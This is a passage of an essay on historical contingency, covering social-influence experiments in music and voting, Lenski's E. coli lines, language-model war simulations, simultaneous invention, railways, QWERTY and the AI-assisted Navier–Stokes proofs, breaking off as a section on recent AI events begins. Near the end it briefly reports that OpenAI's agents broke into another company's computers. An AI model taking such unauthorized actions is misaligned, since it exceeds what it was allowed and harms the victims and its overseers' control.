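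Some of this variation would occur even if nobody influenced anybody. In the first experiment a typical world had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, and chance would often move a count of 17 up or down by four. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent listeners into random halves a thousand times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. In both experiments, downloads were also spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the second audience was 74 per cent female and the first 36 per cent.

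The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another. A critic who knew only the world where it came first could easily have explained why it was bound to succeed. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because the same song can do so differently from one world to another, rather than because they misjudge the songs or the audience.

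### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts made a much larger change. They let people download songs for a while, then inverted the chart in two worlds. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants took the false counts for real ones.

Many songs kept some of their false popularity, but the best ones recovered. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, re-examined the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of them the swap had put the weaker song ahead, and its lead shrank every time. Among the later participants, the song that had been moved from the top of the list to the bottom got 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song it had swapped with, and 99 against 58 in the other. The experiment ended before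 the correction was complete.

Salganik and Watts also found that people downloaded fewer songs overall after the inversion. People who tried the supposed favourites, disliked them and left would not have come back even if the ranking eventually recovered, so for them the effect persisted.

Van de Rijt found signs of the same correction in the original eight worlds, where nobody had falsified anything. He compared each song's rank in a world with its rank among independent listeners, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. In the first experiment, the correlation averaged 0.63 in the first half and 0.78 in the second. Random samples of independent listeners gave 0.79 for the second half, so by then quality predicted new downloads almost as well as it could. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still well below the 0.75 that random samples gave.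 The correlation fell in one of that experiment's worlds, where listeners in both halves preferred a song that was not especially popular elsewhere to the one that led all seven other worlds.

This seems to contradict Salganik and colleagues, who reported that unpredictability stayed fairly stable as their experiments went on, but they measured all the downloads so far, while van de Rijt measured only the new ones. Suppose an early accident gives a song twenty extra downloads and everyone afterwards chooses on quality alone. The accident then has no effect on new downloads, but the song keeps its extra twenty, which become a smaller share of the total as downloads accumulate. How quickly the accident's effect disappears therefore depends on the measure used.

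Van de Rijt suggests that influence may even have helped the worlds correct their wrong early favourites. Half the participants listened to no more than one song, so the first arrivals, with nothing to guide them, often missed the best ones. Later arrivals could start with songs that other people had liked.

### When a lead sustains itself

Van de Rijt proposes that an inferior option can stay ahead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. This condition can fail even when popularity influences everyone.

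In his example, 15 per cent of people would choose option A if left to themselves, but by accident 95 per cent of the first group choose it. Suppose that later groups are the same size and that their members compromise halfway between their own preferences and the overall share they see. Then 55 per cent of the second group choose A, and its overall share falls to 75 per cent. The third group sees that 75 per cent, and 45 per cent of its members choose A. The accident is absorbed slowly because each new group adds to a longer record of earlier choices. A keeps its overall majority until the seventh group. After that, halving the gap between A's overall share and 15 per cent takes roughly three times as many further choices as people have already made, so a slow recovery can easily look like a permanent change if an experiment stops early.

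Older experiments fit the same account. When Solomon Asch had a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, the real subject agreed with them 37 per cent of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, this fell to 9 per cent. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, van de Rijt and others gave some new projects four donations each and others none. The projects given four attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

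Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough to see how the process ended. Participants chose between the two options in each of seven pairs, which included pictures, pieces of music and election candidates. Even when the less appealing option started with a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, it had lost its majority by the end in every case. The result applies to choices where people can easily see every option, gain nothing by matching others and face no punishment for disagreeing.

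Other experiments did lock in, and Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain the difference by how people respond to a narrow lead. Suppose that 45 per cent of people choose A and 55 per cent choose B when the two are equally popular, so the difference in appeal, *d*, is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that people are 20 points more likely to choose A when it is just ahead than when it is just behind, a jump called the marginal majority effect, *M*. With A just ahead, 55 per cent choose it, which is more than its current share, so the lead can last. If *M* were only 6 points, 48 per cent would choose A when it was just ahead, and the lead would disappear.

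Whenever *M* is greater than *d*, the less appealing option can therefore keep a majority permanently, but it first has to get ahead by luck. With *M* at 20 points and *d* at 10, Gelastopoulos and colleagues calculate that it ends up with the majority in at least 13 per cent of runs.

They tested the condition on three experiments, including van de Rijt's. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 28 of the 29 questions where *M* exceeded *d*, but for only 5 of the 26 where it did not. They used the same data to estimate the effects and to test the condition, which makes it look more accurate than it would on new data, but a check with separate subsets gave largely consistent results.

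In one of the three experiments, American participants read 20 statements on social issues and learned whether Democrats or Republicans in their world had so far been more likely to agree. For 19 of the statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree became the more supportive one in at least one of eight worlds. Participants did not learn the size of the gap, so a tiny lead influenced them as much as a huge one. A historian who thinks an early accident decided an outcome can look for this effect of small leads, for example in elections or rankings where being slightly ahead brings most of the attention.

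### One extra vote

Inverting the chart was a drastic intervention. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) made a much smaller one, adding a single vote to individual comments. They worked for five months with a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they gave 4,049 randomly chosen new comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left 95,290 alone.

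The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32 per cent more likely than usual to vote it up, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average. The false down-votes had no such lasting effect on the average rating, although the site, the readers and the size of the change were the same.

After a false down-vote, some readers added down-votes of their own, but others, apparently thinking it unfair, gave the comment an up-vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two responses cancelled out in the average. After a false up-vote, readers gave more up-votes but no more down-votes than usual, so nothing brought the rating back down.

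The site's users generally preferred voting up to voting down, which helps to explain why they corrected unfair down-votes but not undeserved up-votes. Correcting a down-vote took an up-vote, which they often gave anyway, whereas correcting an up-vote took a down-vote, which they gave less often. Watts, the co-author of the song experiments, told MIT News that a general positive bias would make the asymmetry easier to understand. The effect of an up-vote also depended on the topic. It brought extra votes to comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no such effect for economics, IT or general news.

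Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got a different result on Reddit itself. A random down-vote reduced the final scores of comments by 37.4 per cent on average. A random up-vote had no clear effect on the average score of comments, but it raised the average score of posts, the items people comment on, by 11 per cent.

Ranking is the most likely reason for the difference. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered comments by date. Reddit moves low-rated comments down and by default shows only 200 in a discussion, so one early down-vote in a busy discussion can put a comment where hardly anyone sees it. Reddit's readers may be just as willing to correct an unfair vote, but they can't do so if they never see the comment.

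Timing also mattered on Reddit, where Glenski and Weninger delayed some of their votes by up to an hour. The later votes generally had weaker effects on comments, much as later draws from an urn matter less than early ones. Their 37.4 per cent is imprecise because most comments received no votes, so the average depends heavily on a few very popular ones. The program was also supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but 35,704 comments were voted up and 28,952 were left alone. That difference is too large to be chance, and its cause may have affected the scores.

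### Replaying evolution

Biologists have argued for decades about what would happen if evolution could start again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and replaying it. He thought any replay would take a radically different path, because each step depends on earlier accidents.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, holds the opposite view. Unrelated organisms have often evolved the same solution to a problem, and he takes this as evidence that a replay would look much like the original. His article *Evolution*, whose subtitle calls the subject predictable "like any other science", gives the example of the rotating motor that drives the tail of many microbes. It evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, a different group of single-celled organisms. Such cases show that some outcomes can be reached by more than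 one route. But a list of things that evolved repeatedly gives little indication of how many others evolved once, or could have evolved and never did.

Researchers can count both in Richard Lenski's experiment at Michigan State University. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Each lives in its own flask, and every day researchers move some of the bacteria into fresh broth. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later thaw and grow again.

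The twelve populations evolved in parallel in most respects. In all of them, the bacteria came to grow faster on glucose, the sugar in the broth, and their cells became larger. The populations acquired different mutations, but someone who had watched only one flask could have predicted the faster growth and larger cells in the other eleven.

The broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reports that no population evolved the ability to use it for more than 30,000 generations, although each had undergone billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population could use it. The first citrate-eaters grew very slowly on it. Over a couple of thousand generations, their descendants improved until they took over the flask and turned it cloudy, according to National Geographic's *The Birth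 of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*.

One possible explanation was that the population got an extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time. The other was that the last mutation was fairly ordinary but useless without earlier ones that only this population had. Examining the final bacteria could not settle the question, because they would have the ability either way.

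In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed ancestors of the citrate-eaters from different dates and let them evolve again. If the ability depended only on one rare mutation, early and late ancestors should have been equally likely to evolve it. But no citrate-eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion from bacteria frozen during the first 15,000 generations, while later bacteria sometimes evolved the ability again. Blount and colleagues concluded that some mutation before generation 20,000 had made it more likely. In The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*, Lenski called this perhaps the most rigorous demonstration yet of the role of historical contingency.

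*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes two meanings of contingency. An outcome may vary between runs that start from the same state, or it may depend on the starting state. Twelve populations with one ancestor are evidence about the first meaning. Replays from different dates are evidence about dependence on the starting state, which the eight song worlds could not test. A historian who can examine only one run but has good records from many dates is better placed to study this second kind of contingency.

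An outcome that depends on an earlier event can still be predictable if the earlier event was almost certain to happen. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* similarly distinguishes an event that is merely unlikely from one that is quite likely once another has occurred. The evolution of citrate use depended on earlier mutations and was also hard to predict, since even the later ancestors usually failed to evolve it when Blount and colleagues reran the experiment from them.

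Later work changed the explanation of the long delay. Biologists put the first mutation needed for eating citrate into bacteria from many points in the population's history and found that it was already slightly beneficial in the original ancestor. It had failed to spread because *E. coli* in these flasks do not exchange genes, so cells with a small advantage from citrate had to compete with cells that had larger advantages on glucose, and their descendants died out.

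The delay also depended on the conditions in the flask. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favoured any cell able to use citrate, and obtained such cells within 100 generations. Lenski's experiment therefore shows that the ability was rare and dependent on history in bacteria fed glucose every day, not that it is rare in all circumstances.

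Gould and Conway Morris are each right about part of the experiment. If one early mutation had been removed, the bacteria would probably still have evolved to grow faster on glucose, because many other mutations could have had the same effect. But removing the mutation that made it easier to evolve the ability to use citrate might have delayed that ability by tens of thousands of generations. After thirty years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved it.

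### Simulated wars

Researchers have tried to imitate the Europe of June 1914 with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *War and Peace* (2023), by Wenyue Hua and colleagues, introduced WarAgent, a program in which language models play the governments of the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. Each model receives information about its country, such as its leaders, army, resources and history. It then chooses among actions such as mobilising, proposing an alliance or declaring war, and the other models respond.

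For the First World War, Hua and colleagues also varied the event that set off the crisis, to see whether war would still follow. This is the right design for testing the streetcar argument, because only the catalyst changes and the researcher can count how many runs end in war, but it is much less clear whether we can learn anything about 1914 from the count.

A language model learns by predicting the next words in text, and nearly everything written about the summer of 1914 leads up to a war. WarAgent hides the countries' names, but an old empire with a hostile Slavic neighbour, a powerful northern ally and a Russia-sized opponent is easy to recognise. The model may therefore reproduce the ending found in its training text. If the assassin missed and war still followed in 80 runs out of 100, the result could come from strong restoring forces in 1914 or from the model's training on accounts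 of the real war.

The profiles can introduce the same bias. The people who write them know that war broke out, so they tend to include the alliances, grievances and military plans that historians use to explain it. They are less likely to mention that Berchtold was planning a diplomatic campaign that June. A simulation based on such profiles will tend to produce a war, whichever model is used.

The bias could also run the other way. If the instructions say that the archduke survived, the model may continue the story as an alternative history, a genre in which the change nearly always matters. Running the program a thousand times would not correct either bias, because every run would depend on what the model learned in training. As with Kelly's neighbouring districts, the thousand runs would amount to far fewer independent observations.

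Researchers can at least check whether the model recognizes a disguised crisis by asking which real one it resembles, and discard the disguise if the model answers correctly. They can also test it on the crisis of October 1913, which had many of the same causes as July 1914 but ended peacefully. If its simulations of 1913 end in war just as often, the model is not responding to whatever made July 1914 different. If it gets both outcomes right, it may still be remembering them, so it would also have to do the same for obscure crises that it cannot identify.

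Using invented crises avoids the problem that language models remember how particular wars went. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 nuclear crises against one another as the leaders of fictional states. At least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, which no government has done in a real crisis since 1945, so how often such models go to war is a poor guide to how often governments do. Small changes to the rules also had large effects. One of the models, GPT-5.2, was cautious when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This resembles Levy's argument about German generals who expected to lose their chance of victory by 1917, but GPT-5.2's behavior isn't evidence about Moltke's.

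A more direct remedy is to train a model only on text written before the war. In late 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Dominik Loibner, Guohui Jiang and Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text from before fixed dates, the earliest of them 1913. The 1913 model cannot return to the real history by remembering it. But it is much smaller than the leading models, so it is probably worse at following a complicated negotiation. A researcher would also have to tell it what happened between 1913 and the visit to Sarajevo without hinting at what came next. And it would reproduce the expectations of the people whose writing it was trained on, many of whom had been predicting a great European war for years.

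## Inventions: simultaneous discovery, substitutes and lock-in

In a few cases, two people have independently made the same discovery, and each one's work shows what would have happened if the other had never tried. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, only hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had been ill that winter, it seems people would still have had telephones and would have credited Gray.

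In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery, including the calculus, sunspots, oxygen and natural selection. They reasoned that any large population contains enough able people, so the timing of an invention depends mainly on when the things it builds on become available. Nobody could build a steamboat before the steam engine existed, and afterwards several people did. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, though nobody can know it in advance, and it does not depend on a single inventor.

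Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so only those made by one person need a special explanation. Scientists who see a rival's result in print usually drop the same work, so a discovery that two people were about to make is remembered as the work of one. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for this view, since they would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close. Merton (1963) also noted that scholars of every school had repeatedly pointed out simultaneous discoveries for a century and a half, so the idea itself was discovered more than once.

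The best evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, who left many of his experiments unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries, and they can't have borrowed from notes that nobody had read. By 1781 Cavendish had found that the electric current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage. Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827, and Cavendish's notes did not appear until 1879. Physicists would have had the law by 1850 whether or not Cavendish published it, but because he didn't, they went without it for 46 years.

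### How often somebody else would have found it

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that lists of simultaneous discoveries show that such cases are possible but not how common they are, because nobody compiled the lists by sampling all ideas. Merton's proposal is also hard to refute, because a discovery made by only one person can always be counted as one that others were working on but gave up before finishing.

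In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to model simultaneous discovery. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples attract no hand, 368 attract one, 184 attract two, 61 attract three and 15 attract four. Of the 264 simultaneous discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber had studied, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four, which is close to Price's pattern.

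If one of the people is removed, the chance that somebody else had reached for the same apple is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent. This is the catalyst formula with an average of one replacement. Merton's list is therefore compatible with more than a third of discoveries having had no second discoverer at the time. Unlike the blindfolded people in the model, real scientists crowd around the problems that are most ready to be solved, which probably makes the most sought-after discoveries more replaceable than the average one. A discovery that nobody makes one year can also still be made the next.

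If the first discoverer had failed, it might have taken years for someone else to make the same discovery. In Merton's sample, about a fifth of the repeat discoveries fell within a year of each other, but about a third were ten years or more apart.

### Similar discoveries and borrowed ones

Discoveries listed as simultaneous are often less alike than their names imply. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines the subject in terms of people who express a similar idea, which leaves room for large differences. Thomas Kuhn examined twelve men who had supposedly discovered the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850 and found that they had not all said the same thing. Some had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, while others had speculated that all the forces of nature are one.

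Whether an inventor was replaceable can depend on how broadly the invention is described. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Thomas Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. If the invention is a glowing filament in a glass bulb, Edison was easily replaceable. But his lamp also had a thin, high-resistance filament, which made it affordable to light a whole district from one generator, and far fewer people were close to inventing a lamp like that.

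The other difficulty is that inventors who seem independent may not have been, and this may be true even of Bell and Gray. In 1886 the patent examiner Zenas Wilber swore that he had shown Bell the confidential document Gray had filed. Bell denied it, and Wilber had earlier sworn to a different account, so his testimony is weak evidence. But if it was true, only Gray's work was independent. Gray's telephone would then still have existed without Bell, but Bell's might have been later or worse without Gray.

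### Evolution without Darwin

Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) is a counterfactual history of science without Charles Darwin. In Zhao's summary, theories of evolution would still have emerged, and social and political conditions would most likely still have produced Nazism and racism. But natural selection would have played a smaller part in nineteenth-century thinking about evolution, perhaps none, and science and theology would have got on better without Darwin's picture of nature as full of cruelty. The effect of removing Darwin on belief in evolution is therefore absorbed, but the effect on what people thought drove evolution persists for decades.

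The historian Robert Richards objects that, without Darwin, Alfred Russel Wallace or some other naturalist would probably have come up with a very similar theory. He also argues that removing a cause as powerful as Darwin must have effects that nobody could foresee. These objections are in tension, because if nobody can tell what would have happened without Darwin, nobody can be confident that Wallace would have developed a similar theory.

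Wallace discovered natural selection and in 1858 sent Darwin an essay explaining it, but persuading people of it was a separate achievement. Patrick Matthew had published the principle in 1831, in an appendix to a book about timber for warships, and hardly anyone noticed. After the Linnean Society of London heard Darwin's and Wallace's papers together in July 1858, its president remarked that the year had brought no striking discoveries. *On the Origin of Species*, published the following year, changed people's minds. It drew on two decades of collected evidence, and other naturalists already respected its author, whereas Wallace was then a little-known collector in the Malay Archipelago. Wallace had also read Darwin's account of the *Beagle* voyage before he first went abroad, so he might have been different without Darwin.

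This evidence favours Bowler's view for the nineteenth century, but supports it much less for the twentieth, when biologists who understood heredity would have had good reasons to return to natural selection, whoever had first proposed it.

A change can also be absorbed because little depended on the thing removed. Ada Lovelace wrote the first specification of a computer program, for a machine that Charles Babbage never built. Alan Turing responded to her in 1950, so at least one founder of computer science had read her. The philosopher Adrian Currie asks whether her approach made any difference to how computer science developed. If it didn't, the field would have developed the same way without her paper, even if nobody had written a substitute.

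### America without railways

Without a given technology, people might have used an older and worse one, and a historian can try to measure how much worse. Robert Fogel did this for railways in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He estimated their *social saving*, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places in 1890 by canal, river, lake and wagon.

In Fogel's figures, moving a ton one mile cost about 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. Suppose a farm is ten miles from a station and 800 miles by rail from its market. Shipping a ton of wheat costs $7.35, ignoring the cost of loading. Without the railway, the farmer hauls it thirty miles to a canal and ships it 1,000 miles by water, for $11.83. The trip by water costs slightly less than the trip by rail, so the railway's entire saving comes from twenty fewer miles by wagon.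 Fogel also added a cost for canals being slow and freezing in winter, since merchants would have had to keep larger stocks.

The social saving for farm products was at most $321 million, or about 2.7 per cent of the national product. Better roads and about 5,000 miles of new canals would have reduced it to about 1.8 per cent. Fogel thought the higher figure overstated the railways' contribution, because without railways farmers would not have kept sending the same goods to the same places when it cost much more to transport them.

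Fogel also speculated that engineers might have developed the motor car sooner if there had been no railways. Elster, who thought that Americans would have developed railways or an equivalent anyway, replied that a theory of technology good enough to predict the car would probably also predict the railway. A stronger argument that cars would have come sooner therefore makes it harder to believe that railways would never have been invented. This is a serious objection to imagining an America that never had trains. It is a much weaker objection to Fogel's 2.7 per cent estimate, which relies only on boats and wagons that already existed and measures how much railways were worth in 1890, regardless of how likely people were to invent them.

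Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck revisited the estimate in 2016 using a measure called *market access*. A county's market access is

MA = Σ *L* / *τ*^θ

where the sum runs over all other counties, *L* is each one's population, *τ* is the cost of trading with it, and θ describes how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A new line in Ohio can therefore raise the value of a farm in Iowa. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how land values had responded to market access as the network grew between 1870 and 1890, then calculated access with every railway removed. American farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value, an annual loss of about 3.2 per cent of the national product. Fogel's proposed canals would have recovered only about 13 per cent of it.

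Fogel's estimate thus roughly held, though the substitutes he thought Americans would have built look less useful. A severe loss to landowners amounted to a small share of national output because farming was only part of the economy.

The figure rose sharply when Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg turned to manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). They estimated that without railways, the productivity of the American economy in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower. The estimates differ because savings on freight capture the whole benefit only if the rest of the economy is efficient. Suppose cheaper transport leads a factory to use another $100 of labour and materials. In an efficient economy, the extra output is worth about $100 too, so the expansion adds almost nothing beyond the saving on freight. But if the factory had been too small, perhaps because its owner could not borrow,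 the extra output might be worth $130, and the saving on freight would not include the additional $30. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that railways had expanded production in many counties where extra output was worth more than the inputs it required.

In an economy that grows by 4 per cent a year, a loss of 2.7 per cent sets it back about eight months, and a loss of a quarter sets it back more than seven years. Neither figure includes inventions that people made because the railways existed, or the growth of particular cities. Fogel's study is still good evidence that older technologies could have carried much of the railways' crop traffic, but it no longer supports the broader claim that the absence of railways would have had little effect on the economy.

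### Keyboards and increasing returns

Canals and wagons were already in use before the railway, but in other cases an alternative never becomes widely used because everyone has already adopted something else. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arrived at nearly the modern layout in the early 1870s, partly to keep the metal arms carrying the letters from jamming. The layout remained in use after later machines eliminated that problem.

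David argues that QWERTY lasted because typists and typewriters have to match. Each office that bought QWERTY machines gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices a reason to buy the machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so they built machines with the layout typists already knew. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, and David cited wartime US Navy tests in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

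Brian Arthur described the general process in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, buyers arrive in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it (*increasing returns*). At first, all the buyers choose the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. Once either technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who would have preferred the other choose the leader, and from then on its lead only grows.

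Suppose a buyer's natural preference for technology A or B is worth slightly less than 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once one technology leads by 20 adopters, every later buyer chooses it. If neither starts with a lead, the market takes 400 purchases on average to lock in. A wins 52.5 per cent of the time if the first buyer chooses A, and 47.5 per cent if the first buyer chooses B, so changing that one purchase changes the winner in only one history out of twenty. Accidents can entirely determine which technology wins, even when no single early accident was likely to decide it.

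In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story that QWERTY locked out a better keyboard. They pointed out that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion during the war, and that the report on the Navy's tests of his layout compared groups of typists unfairly. In a government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout, and then improved less than a group who had spent the time practising on QWERTY. Rival keyboards had also competed in public typing contests in the 1880s and 1890s, so QWERTY did not win for lack of competition. Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished cases where early events only affect the outcome from cases where people end up with a worse product that they could feasibly have avoided, and argued that the second kind is rare.

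Their evidence makes it doubtful that QWERTY is a costly mistake. But a small change can persist even if the result is no worse, and lock-in is easier when the options are nearly equal, because nobody gains much by switching. This also follows from Gelastopoulos and colleagues' condition for their experimental markets, that the pull of a narrow majority must exceed the difference in appeal. If Sholes had swapped two letters in 1873, people would very probably be typing on that layout now. French and German typists have kept variants of QWERTY with several letters in different places for about a century.

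Lock-in is therefore most likely when people benefit a lot from using what others use, the alternatives differ little in quality, and switching alone is difficult. It weakens if users can convert easily between standards, or if newcomers greatly outnumber existing users. It can also end abruptly if a few organisations can agree to switch together, whereas millions of typists have no comparable way to coordinate. Most railways in the American South used a wider gauge than those in the North until 1886, when the companies moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

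### The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Mathematicians study both with and without an outside force pushing on the fluid, and the official Navier–Stokes problem allows a solution with a force as long as the force is smooth. Within about three months of 2026, two teams using AI proved four versions of blowup:

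| Date | Team | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | Smooth |
| Found early September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| Found 5 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| Released 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| Released 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, announced their first result just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof twelve hours later. The close timing resembles that of Bell and Gray with the telephone, and it might suggest that either team could have replaced the other.

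Chance alone is a poor explanation for the timing. If breakthroughs on these equations came independently about once every ten years, the probability of a second one within three weeks of the first would be about 0.6 per cent. New AI models may have suddenly made the problems solvable by anyone who tried, or one team's progress may have influenced the other. Either would explain the timing, but only the first implies that OpenAI would have found its proof just as soon without Buckmaster and Alpöge.

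OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. These rumours and a jump in its new model's performance inspired it to try all the open ones. It later realised that one rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, commented in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem. Without the rumour, OpenAI would still have had the model and might have run the same test a few weeks or months later. On this account, removing Alpöge and Buckmaster would delay the proof but not prevent it.

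Buckmaster suspects a closer connection. In a public statement, he said that almost nobody else was using a smooth force to attack these equations, and he had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replies that it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, so the agents could have considered one without a leak. It also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had solved Euler by totally different means but Navier–Stokes by a method similar to the pair's.

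The Euler proof is the better evidence of independence, since OpenAI's agents did not use the force that Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof relied on. On Codex, OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem...*, the company said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the project, which had been going for most of a year. The two sides also disagree about who tried to exclude whom from credit (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's denial), but that dispute does not settle whether the proofs were independent.

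Both teams certainly depended on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force, by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao 2026) likewise describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's work as building on theirs. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Because two teams did this, there is some evidence that someone else would have taken this step if either team had not. The two results are almost no evidence that others would have done what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did, since both teams started from their papers.

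Evidence about a world without those papers has to come from work that used a different method. Most specialists had been using computers to find an approximate blowup, then trying to prove that an exact one lies nearby. In the same week of September, Tao (2026) drew attention to a promising candidate for Euler that a third group had found in this way. He called it "completely independent", though the group had not yet proved that it worked. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the Navier–Stokes proof Alpöge and Buckmaster released in November follows one of the expected paths of this kind. That proof makes it look likely that blowup would eventually have been proved without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It can't show how soon, because by November everyone knew that the problem with a force had been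 solved, and the same two mathematicians took both paths.

An AI discovery can at least be rerun under changed conditions, unlike Bell's or Darwin's. OpenAI could restart its agents from a saved copy of the model and remove Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers from the stored web pages the agents can read. If the agents still found a proof in most runs, those papers would look much less necessary. But, as with the simulated wars, the model may remember them from its training, so a fair test would need another model trained without them. Even the simpler test would be expensive, since OpenAI priced a similar effort for a customer at $15 million.

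## What recent events in AI show about absorbed and lasting changes

Four recent events in AI show how hard it is to tell what a single decision or accident changed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

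Four cases without a comparison group prove very little. Even if all four had ended the same way, the chance of that ending in any one such event could be as low as 47 per cent, by the same arithmetic that gave 69 per cent for eight identical reruns. All four are also famous, which a change that vanished without trace probably would not be. Three are less than six months old, so nobody knows which of their effects will remain in ten years. The four cases are more useful for working out which outcome changed and what could undo the change.

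### Six weeks or three days

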